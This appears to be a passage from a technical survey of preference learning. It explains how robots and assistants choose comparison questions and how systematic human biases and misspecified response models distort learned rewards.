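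A constant β also favours extreme options. If the reward is a weighted sum, doubling every difference between two options doubles the reward gap, which reduces mistakes just as doubling β would. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when options are so different that they lack common ground. In their model, each person has an ideal item and prefers items closer to it. The error in judging an item grows with its squared distance from the ideal, so a pair becomes hard to judge when both items are far away. The most informative pair then lies a moderate distance to either side of the agent's best estimate of the ideal, along the direction in which the agent is most uncertain. With constant noise, the same criterion favours pairs that are far apart. An agent therefore needs to know how people handle very different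 options before deciding whether to ask about such options.

### Volume removal and identical options

Sadigh and colleagues' driving system used an older criterion, volume removal. The agent multiplies the prior by the likelihood of an answer, skips the usual division by P(answer), and counts how much probability has disappeared. An answer with probability P(q) under the current belief removes 1 − P(q), so the expected removal is

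Σ P(q)(1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

Bıyık and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query with identical options maximises this score. The probabilities of K answers sum to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K, and no query can score more than 1 − 1/K. If all K options are identical, the softmax rule gives each probability 1/K under any weights, so the query reaches this maximum. The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging over w instead of afterwards, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. In the flight example, the $8 question scores 0.475, the $11 question 0.408 and two identical flights 0.5.

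Volume removal had still worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, which tends to stop at a local maximum that may be more informative than the global one. But volume removal can still choose questions whose options are nearly identical. If a robot is learning how fast to move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres a second is possible, it may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can tell the two motions apart. Information gain avoids such questions because it subtracts the person's uncertainty, and it takes about the same amount of computation.

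### Easier questions, in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in the same simulations they used to test the "about equal" answer. The four tasks were controlling a simple mathematical system, driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. In each task, the robot chose from 500,000 possible questions. It learned the weights faster with information gain in every task, with or without the "about equal" answer. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions did.

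In the user studies, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot. For each task, participants saw 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, significantly so in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of those two tasks, they compared behaviour optimised for the weights that each method had learned, and significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The experimenters left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because computing its best motion would have taken too long.

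The studies are small, but the preference for the resulting behaviour is good evidence that asking easier questions didn't reduce what the robot learned. People may still misjudge what the robot has learned. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer version of the work, cites later research in which easy questions could make people think the robot hadn't understood them.

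The questions also don't stay easy. Once the belief is narrow, the information gain is roughly proportional to

β² × p(1 − p) × (variance of the reward gap under the belief)

where p is the probability that the person picks the first option. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at one half. When the assistant has nearly pinned down Alice's price for avoiding a red-eye, the most informative fare is the one at which she can hardly decide.

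### When to stop asking

Each question takes time, so Bıyık and colleagues give each query a penalty c(Q), measured in the same units as information. The robot picks the query with the highest I(Q) − c(Q) and stops if that value is negative. After Alice's two answers, the best remaining question about a single price difference would yield about 0.3 bits, down from 0.48 at the start. An assistant with a penalty of 0.4 bits per question would stop there.

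In one set of simulations, the cost was lower for queries whose options differed mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret. The rule stopped questioning close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The experimenters tuned the level of the cost on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others.

Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that stopping is optimal exactly when no single question is worth its cost. The proof relies on earlier answers only reducing, on average, what a given later question adds. This holds when the questions are fixed in advance, but a robot can choose its next question after hearing the last answer.

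Suppose Alice has strong views about either seats or airports, and the assistant doesn't know which topic she cares about or what she wants. A question about the wrong topic gets a random answer, so asking about either topic gains 0.5 bits. The only other question is which topic she cares about, which she answers correctly 85 per cent of the time, for a gain of 0.39 bits. If each question costs 0.55 bits, none of the three is worth asking on its own. But asking which topic matters and then asking about that topic gains 0.39 + 0.85 = 1.24 bits, for a cost of 1.10. The rule is a sensible default for a robot that looks one question ahead, but it can make a robot that plans further ahead stop asking too early.

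The same gap undermines another theorem in the 2019 paper, which stated that choosing the best question one at a time would come close to the best possible sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* withdraws that guarantee, because diminishing returns need not hold after particular answers, but it keeps the stopping theorem.

It also proves that a robot should collect any demonstrations before choosing its questions, because the questions can then address what the demonstrations left open. In simulation, one demonstration followed by 10 questions taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 questions did without a demonstration, depending on the task. On the reaching task, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, apparently because they were of low quality and concentrated the robot's belief on the wrong reward functions.

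### Telling people where to look

Merker and colleagues address this problem of misleading demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may focus on keeping the cup away from the laptop and forget about the person sitting nearby. A robot that learns from those demonstrations will be confidently wrong about the forgotten feature and will use its early questions to correct the error.

Their robot first sorts the features into three groups. It uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to identify which relevant features the person taught well and which they neglected, and a language model to identify those irrelevant to the task. It then edits its Gaussian belief, keeping what it learned about the well-taught features, discarding what it learned about the neglected ones, and pulling the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about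 the neglected features, so maximising information gain automatically produces questions about them.

The robot can also say which features it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on them. To model the effect, Merker and colleagues replace the single β with one for each feature:

P(A) = exp(Σ βₗ wₗ Φₗ(A)) / (exp(Σ βₗ wₗ Φₗ(A)) + exp(Σ βₗ wₗ Φₗ(B)))

The sums run over the features l. Without an explanation, every βₗ has the same value. With one, βₗ keeps that value for the features the robot mentions and drops to zero for the rest, as if the person didn't see them.

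In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or coffee past a laptop. The simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Averaged over the 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief led to 13.0 per cent higher reward than the standard method after 5 questions and 11.3 per cent higher after 10. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after 4 questions in one of the stove settings.

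When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined. When the robot used explanations without editing its belief, it ended up performing worse than the standard method in both scenes, whether the demonstrations had neglected one feature or two.

In the flight example, the explanations lose information about how Alice weighs fares against departure times. If the assistant tells her to look only at departure times, the fares drop out of the likelihood. Any choice between a red-eye and a day flight then provides 0.25 bits, whatever the prices. Choosing the day flight is strong evidence that she dislikes red-eyes, but it favours a value of $6 over $3 by a ratio of only 1.05. The assistant can no longer find the fare at which she would switch, which it needs to know to book for her. In Merker and colleagues' simulations,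 the cap on the length of w made this worse. As the weight on the mentioned feature grew, the weights on the others had to shrink, and no answers corrected them.

Twelve people then tried all four combinations of the standard or edited belief, with or without explanations. In each, they answered 10 questions about a task in which the demonstrations had neglected the laptop and 10 about one in which they had neglected the person. The edited belief and the explanations each raised the reward (both p < 0.001), and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). Explanations made the questions easier to understand and answer, and lowered perceived workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer them. One liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, another didn't know how much priority to give the named feature,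 and a third liked balancing the features without help.

The study's design favoured the method. The experimenters told participants what the robot should do, including staying away from the laptop, so someone told to focus on the laptop already knew the right answer. The robot also received the correct list of neglected features instead of having to infer it. With only 10 questions per task, the study probably ended too soon to show the later decline seen in simulation. A natural remedy for this decline, which Merker and colleagues leave to future work, is to widen the person's attention again as the robot resolves the neglected features.

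### When the response model is wrong

All of these methods use the response model both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. An error in the model can therefore lead the robot to ask the questions on which the model is most wrong.

Suppose the assistant can show Alice two flights side by side or as entries in a dense timetable. It correctly assumes β = 1 for the side-by-side display, but it assumes β = 5 for the timetable, which confuses her so much that her true β is 0.2. For the choice between the $6 red-eye and the $8 day flight, it expects 0.47 bits from the side-by-side display and 0.90 from the timetable, so it keeps using the timetable. Each timetable answer actually carries 0.04 bits, but the assistant treats it as nearly conclusive. Choosing at random would have used the side-by-side display half the time. Ghosal and colleagues' robot similarly overrated demonstrations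 and kept asking for them.

A wrong β can do less harm if it is the same for every question. When the assistant has a narrow belief about a single unknown, such as how much Alice would pay to avoid a red-eye, it asks questions near the point where it expects her answers to split 50:50. An even split means the two options have equal reward whatever the value of β, so these questions tend to correct the assistant's estimate of the unknown.

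Errors in the form of the model are harder to escape. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line is a reasonable compromise if the data cover the whole range, but a line fitted to only part of the range can be badly wrong elsewhere. A method that chooses its own data may concentrate on such a part. In their linear models, the most informative measurements don't depend on earlier results, so surprising data never change what the method measures next. They found that the bias grew as the model became more wrong and shrank when the model assumed more noise. The same pattern held in a simulated preference-learning experiment. The benefit of assuming more noise is a further reason to err towards a low β.

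*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared questions chosen by information gain with questions chosen at random, using simulated people who made choices such as which patient should receive a kidney. Each setting had 50 simulated people, who each answered up to 50 comparisons, and the fitted reward was always linear.

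- With ordinary noise, where people err more on close pairs, information gain stayed ahead of random questions even when the noise was high.
- When a person's weights varied randomly from one question to the next, it did about as well as random questions at almost every level of noise.
- When people used if-then rules, considered features that the model lacked, or let one feature change the importance of another, its advantage shrank as the mismatch grew. With if-then rules and few features, it was sometimes worse than random.
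- When preferences changed partway through, it recovered well with 5 features. With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its earlier questions to suit preferences that no longer applied.

Keswani and colleagues used one model to choose the questions and another to fit the answers, so their results may differ for an agent that uses a single belief for both. The results still suggest that the form of the response model matters more than the amount of noise when choosing questions.

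### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

An agent with a correct response model can still ask pointless questions if it measures information that doesn't affect its decision. Suppose Alice's next booking is a choice between a red-eye and a day flight that costs $1 more. She should take the day flight whether avoiding a red-eye is worth $3 or $6 to her, so the assistant only needs to know whether the value is zero. At β = 1, the $8 question gives 0.39 bits about that decision, the $9 question 0.34 and the $11 question 0.19. The $8 question is therefore the best of the three to ask here, although the $9 question was the best for learning w.

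Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, make this argument in general. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, and an agent that maximises information about w spends questions on telling them apart. It also treats every weight as equally important, including those that affect only a few trajectories. Their alternative starts with a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two reward functions behave, for instance whether they rank trajectories in the same way. The agent then chooses the query that maximises

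Σ E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / P(q)

where the sum runs over the possible answers q, and w and w′ are independent draws from the current belief. The score is the average similarity that two draws would have after the person answers. Once all the plausible rewards lead to the same behaviour, further questions can't raise it, even if the weights are still uncertain. Ordinary information gain is a special case in which f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w.

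The method is especially useful when the robot learns in one setting and acts in another, because f can compare behaviour in the setting where the robot will act. Ellis and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 15 features, on a feeding task where the robot learned with one arm and then used another, and on Reddit comments, where it learned about writing quality from a veterinary forum and then judged comments on philosophy. Simulated users gave the correct answer about 95 per cent of the time. In all three tests, the behaviour-based versions matched the true reward in the new setting better than information gain did. The best choice of f was less clear. On the Reddit task, the version designed to predict people's choices beat the version designed to match rankings, even on the ranking measure.

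*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* had already proposed a behaviour-based criterion. It looks for the two plausible sets of weights for which acting on one when the other is true would lose the most reward, and shows the person the best path under each. This focuses the questions on serious mistakes, but the robot must be able to compute the best path for any weights. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) keeps information gain but applies it to treatment effects. Clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes, and the method chooses the comparison expected to reveal most about the treatment effects that will be calculated from their preferences, averaged over the patients concerned.

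These criteria depend on knowing how the agent will use the reward. If the assistant prepares only for day flights that cost $1 more, it has little reason to find out whether Alice would pay $3 or $6 more, and it will be unprepared when the difference rises to $4. The criteria also rely on the response model, since P(q | w) appears in Ellis and colleagues' formula as it does in information gain. If the assistant overrates Alice's ability to read a timetable, it may still show her one even when it chooses questions by behaviour.

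## When people err in a consistent direction

The softmax rule models mistakes as random errors, which average out if the assistant asks Alice enough questions. Other mistakes are always in the same direction. If a booking site prints fares in large red type, Alice may give too much weight to price every time, and asking her again will repeat the mistake.

### Growing sure of the wrong reward

Suppose Alice would, on reflection, pay $3 more to avoid a red-eye, but each dollar of fare feels like $1.50 to her while she is on the site. When a day flight costs $2 more than a red-eye, the difference feels like $3, so the two flights seem equally good and she picks each half the time. If each dollar felt like a dollar, she would pick the day flight 73 per cent of the time.

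The assistant knows nothing about the red type. It assumes β = 1, gives values of $2 and $3 equal probability, and keeps asking this one question. If her answers are independent and split in exactly the expected proportions, the assistant gives her true value, $3, these probabilities:

| Number of answers | Alice makes only random errors | Alice also overweights price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
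| 10 | 75% | 23% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 99.998% | 0.0006% |

With more answers, the random errors average out, but the directional error gets worse because each answer multiplies the odds against the truth by about 1.13 on average.

The same thing happens with any response model. Write P*(a) for how often the person really gives answer a. After n answers to a question, the log-likelihood of w is close to n times the sum of P*(a) log P(a | w). The weights that come out ahead are therefore the ones that minimise

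D(w) = Σ P*(a) log(P*(a) / P(a | w))

averaged over the questions the agent asks. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted answers lie from the real ones. If the model is correct, D is zero at the true weights. If it isn't, the posterior still piles up wherever D is smallest, and the odds against all other weights grow exponentially with n. Bayes' rule has no mechanism for widening the belief when even the best fit is poor.

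The location of the minimum depends on which questions the assistant asks. If the day flight costs d dollars more, its advantage feels like 3 − 1.5d to Alice, while the assistant models it as w − d. The assistant therefore infers w = 3 − 0.5d, which is $3 if it only asks about flights at the same price, $2 if the day flight always costs $2 more, and $1 if it always costs $4 more.

If the assistant fits β as well, this inconsistency disappears but the error remains. The assistant infers w = $2 and β = 1.5, which predict her answers perfectly at every price. It then books a red-eye whenever the day flight costs between $2 and $3 more, and each booking loses her up to $1. Comparing its predictions with her answers would not expose the problem, and asking other customers would not either if the red type affects them all in the same way.

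### Temptation and false beliefs

A smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day is a more familiar case. An agent that models this person's choices as softmax would conclude that they prefer smoking to not smoking, and would grow more certain with each cigarette. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the example to argue that a model can predict behaviour well and still miss what a person values.

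One alternative is to include the error in the response model. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to a person today, so they prefer $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 to them today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. They will therefore plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the $100 becomes available.

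In the examples, a person walks around a small map looking for lunch. A "naive" planner sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" planner foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model still uses the softmax rule for each step, but jointly infers the rewards of the restaurants, the person's beliefs about which are open, the strength of discounting, whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and the noise.

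In one example, a person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the longer route. A model that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same maps. One group of 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut lunch, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. Another 71 people, without this background, more often suggested a false belief (the walker didn't know that a nearer shop was open) or a simple preference. The model's three most probable explanations matched theirs.

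The last experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 59 per cent. But the stated margin of 7 points around 54 per cent includes an even split, and a 95 per cent interval for 50 separate yes-or-no answers would be about twice as wide. The walker was also fictional, so the experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those people make about each other, but not that the model or the people would be right about a real person's preferences.

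People can also hold false beliefs about the robot they are judging. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum that gets stuck on hardwood and so cleans everywhere except the living room. An owner who doesn't know about the hardwood problem gives it a low rating. Taken as a reward signal, that rating marks the robot's best available behaviour as bad. Gong and Zhang's method jointly infers the reward weights and the owner's beliefs about the robot. They tested it in simulation, with users who confused the robot's controls, and in a study where the robot's appearance misled people. They report that it recovered the true preferences, while methods that assumed accurate beliefs could learn the opposite.

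### Risk

In a game devised by Kwon and colleagues, a person and a robot arm stack cups together. A stable tower always earns 20 points. An unstable one earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses four times in five, so it earns 21 on average. Most of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable tower, but the softmax rule gives that choice a probability of at most one half for any β of zero or more.

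An agent that learns rewards from this behaviour would be misled. If three quarters of people choose the stable tower, an agent that assumes β = 1 per point infers that the stable tower is worth 1.1 points more than the unstable one, when it is actually worth 1 point less.

Kwon and colleagues model such choices with cumulative prospect theory, which comes from behavioural economics. People in this theory distort both rewards and probabilities before they choose:

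v(R) = Rᵃ for gains, and −λ(−R)ᵇ for losses

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When a and b are below 1, people perceive differences between large sums as smaller than they are. When λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains, and when γ is below 1, people overweight small probabilities. Losses have a separate γ. The softmax rule then applies to the distorted values.

In the first test of the theory, thirty people decided whether to accelerate through a yellow light, risking a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning a rental car late. Most stopped even when the light had only a 5 per cent chance of turning red, although accelerating was then better on average. The risk-aware model matched people's choices more closely than the softmax model, with an average log KL divergence of −5.7 against −3.3 (lower is better). All of this advantage came from the 5 per cent case. When the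 light nearly always turned red, people chose well and the two models did equally well. When one option was far better than the other, people also chose well, in 93 per cent of trials.

The gap between the models was wider on the cups, at −8.7 against −1.3. But Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the same choices that they used to score it, and a model with five extra parameters can match a single percentage almost exactly. The laboratory study is better evidence that the difference matters in practice. Ten people built towers with a robot that used each model in turn, and chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The softmax robot kept reaching for the cup that the person wanted. People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot, and its arm travelled less far (both p < 0.05). But a robot that always expected the stable tower would have done as well, and the robot already knew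 the rewards in all of these studies. The studies are good evidence that people depart from the softmax rule in a consistent direction when risks are close, but they do not show how well a robot could learn unknown rewards by correcting for this.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

People can also depart from the model because they answer a different question from the one it assumes. When someone compares two short clips of behaviour, the usual model adds up the reward earned within each clip. Knox and colleagues give an example in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward within its clip, so the usual model favours the first, though most viewers would presumably favour the second.

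They propose that people judge by regret, which here means how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a clip σ is

regret(σ) = V(start) − (reward earned in σ + V(end))

where V is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given position. Suppose a delivery van pays 1 for each step and stands five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5 if reaching the goal earns nothing extra. Two steps towards the goal earn −2 and leave V(end) at −3, for a regret of 0. Two steps away also earn −2 but leave V(end) at −7, for a regret of 4. A softmax rule on summed reward gives each clip a probability of one half. Applied to regret, the rule gives the clip that approaches the goal 0.98.

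The difference between summed reward and regret can reverse what an agent learns. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, driving has a reward of 1 instead of −1, and the summed reward of every two-step clip rises by 4. The usual model then predicts the same answers as before, so no number of answers can distinguish the two rewards. But the van should now drive around for ever instead of hurrying to its goal. Regret changes along with the best behaviour, and Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret always identify the best behaviour.

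To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught a delivery game to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site, and asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. This means the regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 0.57, and the summed-reward model about 0.54, so regret is the better model but still predicts single answers poorly. When they learned rewards from small samples of the answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with large samples both models led to near-optimal driving.

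If people judge by regret but the agent assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for all others. An agent that learned it exactly and maximised its sum would still act well, because any action other than the best would lower the sum. But small errors can make the agent act badly. If the estimate is slightly above zero around a loop in the road, the agent gets a higher total by circling than by reaching its destination.

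#### Changing the person instead of the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports attempts to get people to answer as the model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit their answers. The experimenters used the same delivery game. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it. In others, with nine or ten people per group, they taught people to calculate one of these scores or only reworded the question.

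| Intervention | Answers under the summed-reward model | Answers under the regret model |
|---|---|---|
| Display the score | Closer (p < 0.01) | Closer (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the score, same game | Closer (p < 0.01) | Closer (p < 0.01) |
| Teach the score, then switch to a new game | Closer (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Reword the question | Closer (p < 0.05) | No significant change |

Training for regret may have failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. People in that group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people already judged more by regret than by summed reward.

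A better fit between the model and people's answers didn't always lead to a better learned reward. People trained to add up rewards followed that model closely, but in the game where they had trained, the agent learned worse rewards from their answers than from those of untrained people. The experimenters attribute this to the model, which leaves too much about the reward undetermined even when people follow it. All the participants were also working with a reward they had been taught. When people answer from their own values instead, practice at adding up points might lead them to neglect whatever the points leave out.

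### Habits

Some errors look random across a population but stay the same within each person. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A softmax model given the reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

An agent that doesn't know the reward would count one decision as four and become overconfident. Alice's assistant would become overconfident in the same way if Alice kept repeating her first answer from memory.

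Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax rule to whole policies instead. A policy specifies what the person does in every situation, and its probability is proportional to exp(βJ), where J is its expected total reward. One action is then evidence about which policy the person follows, and so about what they will do next time. There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn a random vector into a policy, rewarding it for policies that are both good and varied. To predict what a person will do, they work out which vectors fit the person's actions so far.

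They tested this on recordings of people playing three layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The ordinary softmax model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as one trained on other people's games, although it used no human data beyond the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes. In several cases a player made the same poor move each time a situation came up, and the policy model learned to predict it.

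Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward throughout and left reward learning to future work. A better predictor of behaviour should help with reward learning, but it isn't guaranteed to. If a model is flexible enough to explain any repeated behaviour as habit, that behaviour becomes weaker evidence of preference.

### People who forget and people who are still learning

Newer work models errors whose cause the agent can estimate. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski model users whose memories decay. The user must look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching exit. At each step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. Simulated users with θ = 0.4 looked at the object for longer before leaving, and those with θ = 0.7 went back to check it again. An agent that assumed softmax choices would have to explain the return trip as noise or as a liking for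 that room.

The agent tracks many combinations of θ and possible memories, and reweights them after each action. Its error in estimating θ, averaged over users with θ from 0 to 1, fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave alone users with good memories, remind moderately forgetful ones what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful ones where to go. No people took part, and the agent knew the goal, the map and the form of the memory loss. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that an agent can measure a bias when it knows the reward, which is easier than learning both at once.

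A person may also err because they don't yet know what they like, as when someone tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from such a person. The answer depends on how the person learns.

One kind of learner improves until their average loss per choice falls to zero. The observer can then do almost as well by guessing that the person's latest choice is their best option, but the person's choices may reveal nothing about how much better that option is than the others. Another kind of learner comes to know the rewards accurately but keeps making softmax errors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer can recover the rewards by counting how often this person chooses each option, if it knows β and the sum of the rewards. They leave some of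 the intermediate cases as conjectures, and haven't tested either kind of learner against human data.

### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from bias?

Alice's answers on the booking site fit two descriptions equally well. In one, she would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye, has a β of 1 and overweights price by half. In the other, she would pay $2, has a β of 1.5 and has no bias. The assistant can't tell which is right by asking more questions on the same site, because both descriptions predict the same answers.

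In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. An agent that knows everything a person would do, but nothing about their planner, therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward that fits the behaviour could be at least half the worst possible loss.

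Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and point to three explanations that need hardly any code beyond the behaviour itself:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs the behaviour.
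- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and maximises it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and is as irrational as possible.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. A realistic account, with human desires and a list of human biases, is probably longer. An account in which the person has the opposite desires and always chooses the worst option is about the same length as the realistic one. Under the softmax rule, this reversal changes the sign of both β and w, which leaves every probability the same.

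The simplicity argument is less conclusive than the one-line proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and make their claim only for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

A more practical reply is that nobody tries to infer preferences from behaviour alone. Requiring β to be positive excludes the mirror-image explanation, and assuming that people choose better than chance excludes many other absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions work, but argue that they are normative and that no amount of observation can supply them. They also note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share many of these assumptions.

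If the assistant asks Alice whether the red type misled her, her reply is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. The assistant still has to assume that what she says on reflection is closer to what she wants than what she clicks is. This is reasonable, and much weaker than assuming that she never errs in a consistent direction, but the data don't imply it.

Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower, which would give the agent a principled theory of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this looks extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

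The theorem is best read as a limit on flexible models. An agent that makes no assumptions about human irrationality learns nothing about human preferences. Each restriction on the planner lets the agent learn something about the reward, but the restriction may be wrong.

### How wrong can the model be?

Every practical model of people is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed slight biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. They also proved that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

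In the flight example, if the two flights cost the same, a β of 1 implies that Alice takes the day flight 95.3 per cent of the time if avoiding a red-eye is worth $3 to her, and 99.8 per cent of the time if it is worth $6. A bias that raises her rate by 4.5 points can therefore double the estimate from $3 to $6. If the day flight costs $3 more, the same bias raises the estimate only from $3 to $3.18. Small biases distort the estimate most where the probability of her choice barely changes with the value she places on avoiding a red-eye, so asking questions that Alice finds hard also protects the assistant against slight errors in its model.

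Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that a wrong β is harmless for ranking policies, but that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong assumptions about how the environment works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the inferred reward passes a given threshold, and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

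The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function of states and actions, so a learned reward can be wrong in many ways where behaviour gives little evidence about it. There are fewer ways to be wrong when an agent learns four weights from well-chosen comparisons. Skalse and Abate's results are a strong reason not to use a learned reward in an environment unlike the one where the agent learned it.

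### Modelling the bias, learning it or tolerating it

A person's bias can help an agent learn what they value, if the agent knows about the bias. Suppose a person passes a snack worth 4 on the way to a restaurant two steps away, which is worth either 8 or 16 to them. A rational person walks on in both cases, so the agent learns nothing. Someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 values the restaurant at 2.7 or 5.3 when they reach the snack, so they walk on only if it is worth 16. The agent can then infer the restaurant's worth from one observation.

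*Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports the same effect in simulations. An irrational person, if modelled correctly, could reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one. Modelling a biased person as merely noisy worked so badly that the agent was sometimes better off ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its prior.

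Correcting for a bias that the person doesn't have is just as harmful. If the walker is rational and the restaurant is worth 8, they walk on, and an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting becomes certain that it is worth 16. Explicit models therefore suit biases that researchers have measured in similar conditions, such as caution about close gambles.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to infer rewards without choosing a bias in advance. A neural network was trained to imitate a simulated person's planner, then used to infer rewards. The method still needed normative assumptions. One version learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, and another started from a near-optimal planner. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated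 a planner, and the loss from that approximation was much larger than the gain from learning. Better networks would reduce the loss, but the method would still depend on a person's biases carrying over from tasks with known rewards to tasks with unknown ones.

Keeping the softmax rule with a low β is the easiest option. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it recovered much of the benefit of a correct bias model for some biases and none for others. In Alice's case, when she overweights price, 100 answers reduce the probability of her true value from 50 per cent to 0.0006 per cent at β = 1, but only to 38 per cent at β = 0.2. After 1,000 answers at β = 0.2, the probability falls to 0.7 per cent. With a low β, the agent still becomes confident in the wrong value, but more slowly, which may be enough if it will only ask a few dozen questions.

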